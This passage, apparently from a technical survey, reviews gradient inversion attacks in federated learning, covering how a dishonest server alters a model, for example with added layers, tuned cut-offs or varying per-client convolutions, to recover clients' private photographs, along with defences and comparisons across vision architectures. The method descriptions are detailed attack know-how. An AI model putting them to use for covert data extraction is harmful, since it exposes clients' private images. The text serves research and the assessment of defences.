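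BatchNorm removes the zeros that SPEAR uses to tell right guesses from wrong ones. In a standard ResNet, it sits between each convolution and its ReLU. In training mode it mixes the error signals of the images in a batch, so an image has a nonzero signal at the convolution even where ReLU set its activation to zero. SPEAR therefore could not check its guesses even if the layer were fully connected.

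The last layer of a ResNet is fully connected, but no ReLU follows it. Each of its inputs is the average of 49 ReLU outputs, so it is zero only if all 49 are. The number of classes also limits the batch size that can be recovered. Each image's error signals sum to zero across the classes, so the gradient of a ten-class output layer has a rank of at most nine, and no factorisation can separate a batch of more than nine images.

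An attacker who overcame all this would still have only the pooled features, which are 2,048 numbers per photograph in a ResNet-50. In VGG-16, the first fully connected layer receives 25,088 numbers per photograph, which keep the 7 × 7 layout of the feature maps.

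## Servers that alter the model to separate the images in a batch

A server that may change the model can get around the architecture that prevents exact recovery on a ResNet. It can put a fully connected layer in front of the ResNet, or choose weights that let one image dominate the gradient. The client still averages gradients over its batch, but the average no longer mixes the images. A larger batch therefore protects the images much less than it does against an honest-but-curious server.

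### Giving each image its own neurons

Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Robbing the Fed*, put a fully connected layer with a ReLU in front of an ordinary network. All its neurons measure the same property of an image, such as its average brightness, but each neuron has a different cut-off and stays off for images below it. If only one image in the batch has a brightness between two neighbouring cut-offs, the gradients of the two neurons with those cut-offs differ by exactly that image's contribution.

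A batch might contain two two-pixel images, (0.2, 0.8) and (1, 0.6), with brightnesses of 0.5 and 0.8 and error signals of 0.1 and 0.3 after averaging. A neuron with a brightness cut-off of 0.4 responds to both images, so its weight gradient is (0.32, 0.26) and its bias gradient is 0.4. A neuron with a cut-off of 0.6 responds only to the brighter image, so its gradients are (0.3, 0.18) and 0.3. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves (0.02, 0.08) for the weights and 0.1 for the bias, and dividing the first result by the second gives the darker image, (0.2, 0.8). This works only if each image has the same error signal at both neurons, which the server can arrange because it also chooses the weights after them. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi used the same freedom to set biases that kept their peeling attack going.

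Fowl and colleagues placed 128 neurons in front of a ResNet-18 and reconstructed a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs with an average PSNR of 75.75 dB, compared with GradInversion's 12.93 dB on a batch of eight. That average includes some failures, though. If the images fall independently into 128 equally likely brightness bands, each is alone in its band with probability (127/128)⁶³, or about 0.61. The server would then recover about 39 of the 64 exactly and get blends of the others, and adding neurons would increase the number recovered exactly.

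The ResNet matters little here because the added layer receives the raw pixels and the ResNet only supplies error signals. BatchNorm can mix those signals across the batch, but this doesn't prevent reconstruction, since an image that leaves a neuron off still adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. The result therefore shows that ResNets don't protect a layer placed in front of them, but not that ResNets are themselves vulnerable.

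A server needs only two such neurons to recover a single photograph, and they add about 1 per cent to the size of a ResNet-18. Fowl and colleagues recovered one photograph this way from a batch of 16,384, accurate to the limits of the computer's arithmetic. The attack works only if exactly one image falls in the band, which they expected to happen in about one batch in four. Their formula assumes that every way of distributing the images among the bands is equally likely. If the images are independent, the highest possible chance is about 37 per cent, and it barely changes with batch size.

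### Silencing every image but one

In *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022), the server changes only the weights and biases of the last layer, which determine how much error signal each image sends back into the network. With suitable values, only images of one chosen class send back any signal. If several images share that class, the server picks one feature and a cut-off value for it. The network then classifies images above the cut-off correctly and with certainty, so they send back no signal, and misclassifies those below, which still do.

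If one image remains, the gradient of the convolutional layers is almost exactly that image's gradient divided by the batch size. Cosine distance is unaffected by this scaling, so the attack by Geiping and colleagues can proceed as if the batch contained only that image.

Wen and colleagues tested this on a trained ResNet-18 with ImageNet photographs. When they estimated the cut-off from other clients' updates, they isolated exactly one image in 39 per cent of attempts, close to the theoretical 37 per cent. A server that can query the same client repeatedly does better, because it can move the cut-off after each response and roughly halve the remaining group. In their test, the server needed about eight queries to isolate one image from 256 with the same label. This search depends on the client using the same images every time, so a client that draws a fresh random batch in each round would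 disrupt it.

Isolating a photograph's gradient does not produce an exact copy, because the photograph still has to be reconstructed by gradient matching. With the altered weights, the best reconstruction in a batch averaged 17.4 dB for batches of 32 and 17.6 dB for batches of 50, compared with 14.0 and 14.6 dB without them.

The supporting proof adds up a separate gradient for each image, so it doesn't cover a ResNet in training mode, where BatchNorm mixes the error signals. A later attack, SEER, exploits this mixing. The server trains the model's weights instead of setting them by a hand-made rule, and they can single out an image by its rank in the batch, such as the darkest. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) reports that SEER isolates an image more than 90 per cent of the time on ResNets and DenseNets, even in batches of 512, but that it depends on BatchNorm.

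### Networks trained on adversarial examples

One image can also dominate part of the gradient when the server does not alter the model. Zhang, Chen and Li (2022), in *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems*, studied clients that use adversarial training. These clients alter each image slightly before every training step so that the network is more likely to misclassify it. Training on the altered images makes the finished model harder to fool.

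The alteration lowers the probability that the network assigns to an image's true class, which makes that image's error signal larger. Suppose the network assigns an image a probability of 0.3 for its true class, and assigns 0.2 for that class to an image of a different class in the batch. The last layer's gradient for the class is then −0.7 times the first image's features plus 0.2 times the second's. The first image's features dominate this sum, so the attacker uses the gradient as an estimate of them and searches for a picture that produces them. The search works better on adversarially trained networks, whose features correspond more closely to what people see in a picture.

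With a ResNet-18 and batches of 256 ImageNet photographs, the researchers recovered the features of about 3,500 of 5,000 test images almost perfectly. With a normally trained ResNet-18, they recovered fewer than 1,000. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the reconstructed images had an average LPIPS of 0.442, slightly better than GradInversion's 0.484 for a batch of eight.

Those figures overstate how well the attack works on a typical batch. The researchers placed each test image in five random batches and reported the best result. They also assumed that no two images in a batch share a label, which they considered reasonable for 256 images and 1,000 classes. In a random batch of that size, about 58 images would share a label with another, and the attack would blend their features.

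The attacker needs only the gradient from one step and clients that train adversarially, without any control over the weights or the architecture. But the server's operator often sets the training recipe, and could ask for adversarial training on legitimate grounds.

### ARES

An added layer is easy to notice, and fishing recovers only one image at a time. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover most of a large batch by changing only the weights. It uses the fully connected layer that many small convolutional networks already have near the end. Cut-offs separate the images there, as in *Robbing the Fed*, but dividing the gradients gives the output of the convolutions instead of the pixels.

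Earlier attacks dealt with this by making the convolutions pass the image through unchanged, but the ReLUs after them set every negative value to zero, and about half the values of a normalised image are negative. Gong and colleagues instead give the first convolution random weights, so that each surviving value is a random mixture of nearby pixels. They then look for the image with the fewest frequency components that fits those values. Photographs need few such components, so the surviving values can be enough to recover the image.

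These are average PSNR scores in decibels. The comparison uses cut-offs with pass-through convolutions, without the extra layer that made *Robbing the Fed* so accurate:

| Images in the batch | 32 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ARES | 92.27 | 90.47 | 37.08 |
| CIFAR-10, pass-through convolutions | 17.35 | 17.20 | 15.08 |
| ImageNet, ARES | 104.89 | 90.72 | 41.61 |
| ImageNet, pass-through convolutions | 16.58 | 15.20 | 14.86 |

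The fall at a batch size of 256 is about as large as images sharing bands would cause. With 1,024 neurons, an image has a band to itself about 97 per cent of the time in a batch of 32 and 78 per cent in a batch of 256.

The network behind these scores had only two convolutional layers, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 neurons and an output layer. The other test network was fully connected. Gong and colleagues tested no residual network, and their method wouldn't transfer directly to a standard ResNet, which lacks the fully connected layer followed by a ReLU that the method needs. They leave networks without that structure to future work. They also give the size of an ImageNet input as 14,784 values, about a tenth as many as in a standard 224 × 224 photograph.

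ARES assumes less than its predecessors. In *Robbing the Fed*, the server must be allowed to add a layer and needs an estimate of how brightness varies among the clients' images. *Scale-MIA* (2023) describes a one-round attack that leaves the architecture unchanged, and tests it on ResNets and other networks. According to Gong and colleagues, however, the server needs a sample of the training data to train a decoder that turns features back into images. On their small network, Scale-MIA scored 28.5 dB for 32 CIFAR-10 images and 27.1 dB for 256, well below ARES. ARES needs only normalised inputs and images with few frequency components.

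Its measured scores are stronger evidence than its theoretical guarantee, which is much weaker than Gong and colleagues suggest. They convert a squared error of at most 0.25 into a PSNR of at least 54 dB, which is correct only if pixel values run from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same error gives 6 dB, which is worse than a uniform grey image would score.

### What a client can notice

Many of these attacks work only if clients use whatever weights the server sends. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *No More Guessing* for their attack on fully connected networks. Wang and Li argue that attackers can't safely rely on it, because an altered-model attack can't be both highly effective and hard to detect.

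Their case is strongest for added layers. When a client loads the server's weights into its own copy of the architecture, common software either reports an error or ignores weights for layers its copy lacks. This does not protect the client if the server also supplies the architecture. Fowl and colleagues had in mind services of that kind, which let outside organisations train their own models on people's phones.

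Altered weights are harder to find. Pass-through filters have one large entry and the rest near zero, so a client can spot them by comparing the largest entry with the others. This check would miss ARES in the first layer, where the filters are random, but would catch it in the second. Another test checks whether one image dominates the batch's gradient. Its score rose from 0.03 to infinity under the fishing attack, but it missed the layer from *Robbing the Fed*, which spreads the gradient over many images.

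Wang and Li therefore propose a warm-up in which the client trains for five steps on 128 of its own images and checks for abnormal jumps in the weights and activations before it sends anything. Scores for a ResNet-18 from an honest server stayed below 4,000, while the fishing attack raised one score to almost 10¹¹. The margin is convincing, but fishing was already easy to detect, and in their main evaluation they report no such scores for SEER, which they consider the hardest attack to detect. The check took less than a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, but would take longer on a phone.

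They also argue that SEER is impractical, because modern networks have largely dropped BatchNorm and because several local training steps overwrite the server's weights. The objection about local training applies to any network, but the one about BatchNorm does not apply to a standard ResNet, which still uses it.

Clients can also add random noise to their updates, which Wen and colleagues consider the best defence. The noise has to be large, and it usually makes the model less accurate.

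### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose two clients have updates of 3 and 5 and agree on a secret mask of 7. One sends 3 + 7 = 10 and the other sends 5 − 7 = −2. Neither number reveals an update, but they add up to 8, the sum of the two updates.

For an honest-but-curious server, combining the clients' gradients turns many small batches into one large batch. A hundred clients with 64 images each together produce a single gradient for 6,400 images. That is well above the limit of about 3,600 CIFAR images for a ResNet-18, so no search could recover them all.

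A server that alters the model can separate clients' images even when it sees only the sum of their gradients. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) puts a convolution and two fully connected layers in front of a ResNet-50 and sends each client a different convolution. Each convolution passes the image into its own set of channels, so the clients' contributions appear in different entries of the summed gradient. From one sum over 100 clients, each of which had trained for five passes over its data, *LOKI* recovered 5,290 of 6,400 CIFAR-100 images and identified which client each came from. *Robbing the Fed*, adapted to the same setting, recovered 50.

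The attack's designers count about 80 million weights in the added layers, three times as many as in the ResNet-50 that follows them. Most of these weights are zero and compress well, but any client that inspected the model would notice the added layers.

Gong and colleagues combined ARES with the same trick and averaged about 52 dB for 640 images from ten clients. They suggest three filters per client, or 30 for ten clients, but the first layer of their network has only 12, so they presumably used a wider network for this test.

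Clients can protect themselves against a server that sends them different models by deriving their masks partly from the model they received, so that the masks cancel only if all the models are the same. This fails where clients legitimately hold different versions, as in systems that don't wait for slow devices. It also doesn't stop a server that sends every client the same altered model. LOKI still works in that case, with a slightly lower recovery rate and larger added layers, but the server no longer learns whose images it has. Fowl and colleagues conclude that against such a server, secure aggregation hides who owns the images but not what they show.

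### Who would do this

*Dealing Doubt* (2024), a survey of threat models, argues that taking control of the central server may be unrealistic because operators usually guard it heavily. This is a good reason to doubt attacks by outsiders, but it doesn't rule out an attack by the operator. Wen and colleagues describe a company that adopts federated learning to satisfy privacy law while secretly extracting the data. Even an outsider would need control of the server only briefly, since several of these attacks take a single round.

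An operator who alters the model risks being found out. An honest-but-curious operator, who only analyses ordinary updates, leaves no trace on the clients' devices. An altered model is evidence, and a client that keeps a copy can have it examined months later, even if it noticed nothing at the time.

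## Learned image priors and whether they add information

An honest-but-curious attacker has to work with whatever the gradient contains, but can add outside knowledge of what photographs look like. GradInversion did this crudely with its smoothness and BatchNorm terms. Later attacks use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. Their reconstructions often look much better, but it is harder to tell how much of each picture came from the gradient.

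The earlier two-pixel example shows how such knowledge can help. A client averaged the gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two copies of the grey image (0.25, 0.75) would have produced the same gradient at that neuron. An attacker who knows that every pixel is either 0 or 1 can reject the grey pair. Only (1, 0) and (0, 1) then fit, so the attacker recovers the batch exactly. But if the client had two grey images, the same attacker would return the same black-and-white pair, which would match the gradient perfectly even though both images were wrong.

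A prior can also help the attacker search for the image. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* points out that a generator provides a plausible starting point and reduces the number of bad solutions where the search can get stuck. In that case the prior adds no information about the private image and only helps the attacker use what the gradient already contains.

### A flow-matching prior

Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2026), in *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser*, built their attack on flow matching, a way of training image generators. Training takes a photograph x₁ and an image of random noise x₀, and picks a point on the straight line between them:

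xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

The network v takes xₜ and t as input and learns to predict the velocity, x₁ − x₀. If a pixel is −0.4 in the noise and 0.6 in the photograph, its value at the halfway point is 0.1 and its velocity is 1. A user generates a new picture by starting from noise and following the predicted velocity.

The attack uses the network as a noise detector instead. Baglin and colleagues reason that it will predict small corrections for a realistic image and large ones for a noisy image, so they penalise large velocities:

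cosine distance + λ · ‖v(x̂, t)‖² + σ · TV(x̂)

Here t rises from 0 to 1 during the search. Their clients train on five batches before returning their weights, so the attacker compares the total change in the weights with a gradient computed at a point between the old and new weights. The attacker searches for the best point along with the images.

The paper shows that the penalty falls as noise is removed from a picture, but the rest of its reasoning is weaker. At t = 1, xₜ is the photograph itself and contains no information about the noise, which averages zero. A perfectly trained network therefore predicts a velocity equal to the photograph, and the penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, which is lowest for a blank picture, usually mid-grey. At t = 0, the penalty pulls towards the average training photograph. So the term removes noise, but it also favours low contrast, and a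 real photograph doesn't get a penalty of zero.

The most useful comparison is with Surrogate Model Extension (SME), a 2023 attack that matches gradients in the same way but has no learned prior. GradInversion is a weak baseline here because it ran for only 500 iterations, instead of the 20,000 in its original paper. These are average PSNR scores in decibels for CIFAR-10 images and a small convolutional network, after two rounds of training:

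| What the client does to its update | SME | Flow-matching attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.31 | 20.86 | 2.55 |
| Drops the smallest 5 per cent of entries | 16.53 | 18.58 | 2.05 |
| Clips large entries | 15.57 | 16.98 | 1.41 |
| Adds random noise | 16.40 | 17.22 | 0.81 |
| Uses Precode, which adds a bottleneck to the network | 14.71 | 14.95 | 0.24 |

If the prior were supplying details that the gradient lacked, it should help most when the gradient is damaged. It helped least in the two cases where the client added noise or a bottleneck. With ten times as much noise, the attack's SSIM fell from 0.621 without noise to 0.070, so the prior could not make up for a ruined gradient. (That much noise also reduced the model's accuracy to 10 per cent, which is chance level for ten classes.)

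Baglin and colleagues emphasise that they trained the prior on unrelated data, namely ImageNet. That description is fair for the CIFAR-10 tests, but their other dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, is a subset of ImageNet, so the prior may have been trained on some of the private photographs. Even so, it improved the Tiny-ImageNet score by only 0.3 dB, from 15.19 to 15.50.

Baglin and colleagues also attacked two residual networks on CIFAR-10. ResNet-8 scored 17.5 dB with an LPIPS of 0.351, and ResNet-18 scored 19.3 dB with an LPIPS of 0.231. They give no scores for SME on these networks, so we can't tell how much the prior contributed. Unlike in the tests by Guo and colleagues, the deeper network leaked more, but networks that train at different speeds are hard to compare after two rounds. The worst score, 16.5 dB, came from VGG-11, which has no skip connections. Baglin and colleagues suggest that its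 gradients weaken as they pass back through the layers.

Every attack did worse on larger batches, but the flow-matching attack had the lowest error at each batch size, and its lead grew as batches got larger. With batches of eight, it also kept its lead in later rounds of training. Both comparisons seem to use the small convolutional network, not the ResNets. The growing lead is consistent with the prior helping the search, since a larger batch makes the search harder without necessarily destroying the information needed to reconstruct the images.

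Baglin and colleagues don't specify whether the attacker knew the labels, or whether the ResNets ran in training or inference mode.

### Untrained networks as priors

*Generative Gradient Inversion via Over-Parameterized Networks in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a generator can help without pretraining. The attack, CI-Net, feeds a fixed random vector into a convolutional network whose output is the dummy batch. The attacker adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels until the gradients match.

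The only prior is the structure of the generator. Its convolutions and interpolation steps make neighbouring pixels similar, so it produces natural shapes more easily than static. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using the same generator to reconstruct four photographs and four images of pure noise. It recovered the photographs almost perfectly but failed on the noise. They also found that the generator should have more weights than the network under attack. A narrow generator gave poor images, while a wide one reached an SSIM close to 1.

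Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GI-NAS*, noticed that no single generator architecture worked best for every batch. Their attack tries 5,000 architectures with random weights, keeps the one whose first output comes closest to the observed gradient, and then adjusts only that one. The selection takes about 12 per cent of the total time. These are their PSNR scores in decibels on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18:

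| Images in the batch | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack of Geiping and colleagues | 16.3 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| CI-Net | 30.9 | 24.9 | 28.7 | 29.5 | 29.0 |
| GI-NAS | 36.0 | 30.5 | 33.1 | 38.7 | 31.8 |

Batch size had no clear effect on the two untrained generators' results. Zhang and colleagues had reached 31.4 dB on 128 images and 34.1 dB on 256 images. ImageNet photographs at 256 × 256 pixels were harder to reconstruct. On 32 of them, GI-NAS scored 20.0 dB and CI-Net 16.1 dB, compared with 7.1 dB for the attack by Geiping and colleagues.

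An untrained generator has learned nothing from photographs, so the details in these reconstructions must have come from the gradient. Ordinary gradient matching recovered almost nothing from the same batches. This is strong evidence that a gradient can retain almost all the information in a large batch even when the usual search fails to recover it.

Zhang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 whose activation functions they had replaced with sigmoids, as Zhu, Liu and Han had done, and they seem to have given it random starting weights. When Guo and colleagues reran CI-Net, it worked only with sigmoid activations. Yu and colleagues say they followed the earlier setup, which probably means they used sigmoids too. Both Zhang's and Yu's teams treated the labels as known, and neither specifies the BatchNorm mode. A standard ResNet uses ReLU, so the results don't show that its gradients are equally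 easy to invert.

Zhang and colleagues avoided explicit priors because adding a penalty can make the wrong images score better. Suppose the original images match the gradient exactly but have a smoothness penalty of 0.02. A slightly blurred batch with a gradient mismatch of 0.005 and a penalty of 0.01 has a lower total, 0.015, so the search will rank it above the originals. The flow-matching penalty has the same weakness.

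They also argue that the gradient alone may not identify the images. An older generator matched the gradient of 128 CIFAR-10 images to within a tiny error, yet many of its pictures were blurred and looked little like the originals. But the originals would give an error of zero, and CI-Net recovered batches of the same size, so the older generator probably just stopped before reaching an exact match.

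### Starting from the private image

A trained prior mixes two sources of information, and Valadi and colleagues designed a test to separate them. They gave the attacker a better prior than any real one, the private image itself with noise added:

start = (1 − α) · noise + α · private image

They then ran the full attack from each starting point, with the labels known. If the gradient contains the image and the search can find it, the result should be good from any starting point. Otherwise, the result should be about as good as the starting point.

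The test used CIFAR-10 images and five classifiers designed for ImageNet and adapted to small images. Two of them, Swin-T and SwinV2-T, gave accurate reconstructions even from pure noise. On ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, reconstructions got steadily worse as the noise increased. On MaxViT-T, for example, LPIPS rose from 0.014 to 0.131.

An earlier version of the study reported that recognisable content could be recovered from these three resistant networks only when at least 40 per cent of the pixels were already correct. The latest version omits that figure and describes noise blended into every pixel. No pixel would then be exactly correct, so the 40 per cent is probably better understood as the true image's share of the blend. The earlier version also reported that on ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-T the search could make the picture worse than its starting point, even while the gradient match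 improved.

The reconstructions on the resistant networks were still much better than the noisy starting images. Valadi and colleagues attribute much of this to the total variation term, which removes noise from any picture whether or not the gradient helps. That is plausible, and running the attack from the same starting points without the gradient term would test it directly.

They conclude that gradient inversion is limited more by the information in the gradient than by the search, although they say that the test doesn't establish this. Their own measurements also cast doubt on it. At points along the line from noise to the private image, they compared a small step towards the image with ten random smooth steps of the same length. In 76 per cent of cases on MaxViT-T, at least one random step improved the gradient match more than the step towards the image did, compared with 9 per cent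 on ViT-B/16 and 1 per cent on ConvNeXt-T.

On ConvNeXt-T, the gradient almost always favoured the private image over the random alternatives, but the attack still failed. It seems more likely that the search strayed from the path to the image than that the gradient lacked information about it. The images that got worse don't settle the question either, because although they matched the gradient better than the noisy starting image did, the original would match it exactly.

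If the search is the problem, a better prior might still help on such networks. Valadi and colleagues tested priors only as a way to give the search a better starting point. They did not test anything like CI-Net, which changes the search itself.

### Invented and recovered detail

*HalluGen* (2025), a study of image restoration, distinguishes false detail that contradicts the measurement from false detail that agrees with it. In gradient inversion, the measurement is the gradient. An attacker can detect the first kind by running the reconstruction through the model and comparing gradients, but can't detect the second kind from the gradient.

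When a ResNet with BatchNorm runs in training mode, doubling every pixel value in the batch leaves the gradient unchanged, so the gradient does not determine the batch's overall contrast. If a client's photographs were all taken in fog, a trained prior would tend to reconstruct them with normal contrast. The results would look convincing and could match the gradient perfectly, but their contrast would come from the prior.

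An attack is most likely to invent details when it can only choose among the pictures a fixed generator can produce. Generative Gradient Leakage (GGL), a 2022 attack of this kind, gives the generator the label and searches for the input vector whose picture yields a gradient closest to the observed one. Yu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs with a generator trained on ImageNet. When the batch size rose from 4 to 32, GGL's SSIM went from 0.259 to 0.256, while CI-Net's fell from 0.619 to 0.342. Heavy noise in the gradient lowered GGL's SSIM only to 0.232.

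An attack that scores almost the same when the gradient gets worse is probably getting little information from the gradient, even if it looks robust. Guo and colleagues found that batch size, resolution, repeated labels and training had no influence on this kind of attack, and that it returns images with similar content rather than the originals. Baglin and colleagues found that GGL came closer to the original when the batch was a single image, so the gradient can still influence the result a little.

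The choice of metric can hide detail that a prior has invented. Under heavy noise, GGL scored better than GI-NAS on SSIM (0.232 against 0.042) and LPIPS (0.664 against 0.781, where lower is better), but worse on PSNR (9.7 dB against 11.3 dB). Yu and colleagues describe GGL's images as quite dissimilar to the originals. Natural-looking images score better on LPIPS, so a prior that improves LPIPS but not PSNR may be inventing detail.

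A better check is to rerun the attack with the same generator and labels but the gradient of a different batch. If the new reconstructions score about as well against the original photographs, the resemblance comes from the prior. GradInversion's comparison with DeepInversion, which used no gradient, was a control of this kind, but Baglin and colleagues report no such control for their prior.

The prior's training data also matters. On CIFAR-10 batches of four, GGL with its ImageNet generator scored 12.5 dB, below the 16.3 dB of the attack by Geiping and colleagues, which has no generator. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* notes that newer attacks such as GIFD and GI-PIP better tolerate a mismatch between the prior's training data and the private images, but still depend on outside data. A prior trained on the private photographs themselves has the opposite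 problem. Such a generator might reproduce a photograph accurately from a gradient that contains only enough information to distinguish it from the others. The client's privacy still suffers, because the attacker learns which photograph the client used, but the attack would fail on a photograph outside the generator's training set.

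## Modern vision models: Swin, ConvNeXt, ViT and object detectors

Most of the experiments so far used ResNets or small convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers and combine information across patches with attention layers. Others are convolutional networks that copy parts of the transformer design. Valadi and colleagues attacked both types and concluded that modern networks mostly resist gradient inversion. In *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) had found nearly the opposite, that modern designs leak far more than ResNets on small images.

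### Five classifiers and one photograph

Valadi and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server and give it several advantages. The client trains on a single ImageNet photograph, the server knows the label, and they turn off dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training. They argue that neither unknown labels nor dropout would stop a real attacker at such small batch sizes, because other researchers have shown how to get around both. The attack minimises cosine distance with a total variation term, as Geiping and colleagues did, and can add a penalty on the normalisation statistics.

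To rule out a badly tuned attack, they sampled five photographs and ran an optimisation program to find the photograph and settings that gave the best reconstruction from Swin-T, a transformer that computes attention within small windows. They then attacked that photograph on every network, with new tuning and 30 runs from different random starts for each:

| Network | Design | SSIM | Visible in the reconstruction |
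|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | Transformer with small windows | 0.387 | Coarse structure and colours |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional, modelled on transformers | 0.343 | Weak traces of overall colour |
| SwinV2-T | Successor to Swin-T | 0.338 | Weak traces of overall colour |
| MaxViT-T | Convolutions and attention | 0.214 | Almost only noise |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer with 16 × 16 patches | 0.017 | Almost only noise |

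Only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable picture. But the researchers had picked the photograph because it leaked well from Swin-T, and another one might have leaked better from ConvNeXt-T. They say that Swin-T was also the most vulnerable network in preliminary runs on randomly sampled images. That makes the ranking more believable, but it doesn't show how much each of the other networks would leak on the photograph that exposes it most.

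When the client trained on two photographs instead of one, the Swin-T reconstruction was almost entirely noise. The search probably failed long before the gradient ran out of information. Swin-T has about 28 million weights and two photographs have about 301,000 pixel values, so the gradient has roughly 90 entries for each unknown, though many of them may be redundant. GradInversion recovered recognisable content from 48 photographs with about three entries per unknown, although it also knew the private batch's statistics.

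In the CIFAR-10 tests with noisy starting images, only Swin-T and SwinV2-T clearly leaked training images. Valadi and colleagues had adapted all five networks to small images for those tests. In ConvNeXt-T, they replaced the usual first layer, which moves a 4 × 4 filter in steps of four pixels, with a 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time. This raised the network's accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

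### Fourteen steps from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T

Zhang and colleagues compared networks of similar size on CIFAR-10, using the attack by Geiping and colleagues with 3,000 iterations. Reconstructions averaged 36.2 dB for Swin-T but only 11.3 dB for ResNet-50, and 37.9 dB for the larger Swin-S but 11.6 dB for ResNet-101. Two other transformers scored 23.6 and 25.9 dB, compared with 13.8 and 14.7 dB for two other convolutional networks. Reconstructions of ImageNet photographs were also much better from the two Swin networks than from the ResNets, so both studies found that Swin-T leaks at full resolution.

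ConvNeXt-T has no attention layers, yet it scored 31.9 dB. Its designers had started from a ResNet-50 and changed it bit by bit, so Zhang and colleagues could retrace the route and attack each of 14 versions. Every version keeps the earlier changes. These are the steps that matter most, with the error measured on normalised pixel values:

| Step | Change | Mean squared error | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
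| 1 | None (ResNet-50) | 1.51 | 10.6 |
| 3 | Different number of blocks per stage | 1.53 | 10.6 |
| 4 | First layer cuts the image into 4 × 4 patches | 0.90 | 13.0 |
| 8 | No ReLU or max-pooling after the first layer | 0.57 | 15.4 |
| 9 | GELU, a smoother activation, instead of ReLU | 1.05 | 12.4 |
| 10 | One activation per block | 0.022 | 29.9 |
| 11 | One BatchNorm layer per block | 0.020 | 30.6 |
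| 12 | LayerNorm instead of BatchNorm | 0.005 | 36.9 |
| 14 | Finished ConvNeXt-T | 0.018 | 31.9 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra leakage to the patches, the missing activations and LayerNorm. The evidence is strongest for the activations, since removing most of them raised the PSNR by 17.5 dB. In a separate test, they removed activations from different positions in the residual block and found that the one after the addition mattered most. A ReLU there sets every negative value in the sum to zero, including values that the skip connection had carried past the convolutions.

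This may also explain why Valadi and colleagues recovered more from a pre-activation ResNet-18 than from a post-activation one. They attribute this to the position of the normalisation layers, but a pre-activation block also has no ReLU after the addition, and their comparison can't separate the effects of the two differences.

The evidence that patches make reconstruction easier is weaker. Adding them at step 4 cut the mean squared error by 41 per cent, less than the 50 per cent that Zhang and colleagues count as significant, although LPIPS fell by slightly more than half. A blank picture scores about 1 on this scale, so the reconstruction improved but was still bad. Patches may matter more in combination with the later changes, but adding the changes in one fixed order can't show that.

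The LayerNorm step is also hard to interpret, because the researchers gave every convolution a bias at the same time. Bias gradients give the attacker extra information, so some of the 6.3 dB gain may come from them. The researchers again found more leakage when they tested the switch to LayerNorm separately, but this shows that LayerNorm itself increases leakage only if the biases stayed the same.

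### Resolution, the first layer and normalisation

Valadi and colleagues object that this study used networks designed for 224 × 224 images directly on 32 × 32 ones. The objection is reasonable, and the size of ConvNeXt-T's first layer shows why it could matter:

| Test of ConvNeXt-T | Weights in the first layer | Pixel values per image | Weights per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, usual first layer (Zhang and colleagues) | 4,608 | 3,072 | 1.5 |
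| CIFAR-10, adapted first layer (Valadi and colleagues) | 2,592 | 3,072 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, usual first layer (Valadi and colleagues) | 4,608 | 150,528 | 0.03 |

The attack worked only in the first of these tests, where the first layer's gradient has more entries than the image has pixel values. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ResNet-50 in the 14-step comparison has 9,408 weights in its first layer, or three per pixel value, and its reconstructions were worse than a blank picture. A large first layer seems to help only if the later layers don't make the search too difficult.

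Training also differed. The networks that Zhang and colleagues attacked fitted more than 99 per cent of their training images but classified only 82 to 86 per cent of new ones correctly. The adapted ConvNeXt-T classified images much more accurately than the same network with its usual first layer. A test that kept the first layer fixed and varied only the training would show whether the first layer or the training protects the images.

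Valadi and colleagues rate LayerNorm as generally more robust than BatchNorm, but they compare whole architectures. Replacing one with the other in the same network is a better test, even with the added biases. Swin-T uses LayerNorm and leaked in both studies, so LayerNorm alone can't be much of a barrier.

The studies may also disagree because they used different BatchNorm modes. LayerNorm may be easier to attack than BatchNorm in training mode but harder than BatchNorm in inference mode, so both could be right about the networks they tested.

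### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the things in a picture and labels each one, so its loss depends on positions as well as classes. Valadi and colleagues tried to reconstruct single photographs of everyday scenes, taken from the COCO dataset, from the gradients of YOLOv8-nano, a small detector. In their original experiments, attacks on the unmodified network produced only noise or weak overall colour. Simplifying the loss and the data processing did not help.

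They then replaced the network's modules with simpler residual blocks, making it shallower and adding skip connections. Reconstruction worked with these blocks when the client ran in inference mode, but still failed with a pre-activation version in training mode. They attribute the original network's resistance partly to its depth, though the experiment can't separate the effects of depth and skip connections.

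Valadi and colleagues withdrew part of this result in their revised version of October 2026. They found that the unmodified YOLOv8-nano leaks faintly in inference mode, and that attacks in single precision, the usual number format for training, had failed spuriously. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so rounding can hide any smaller gain in cosine similarity and spoil a search that depends on tiny improvements.

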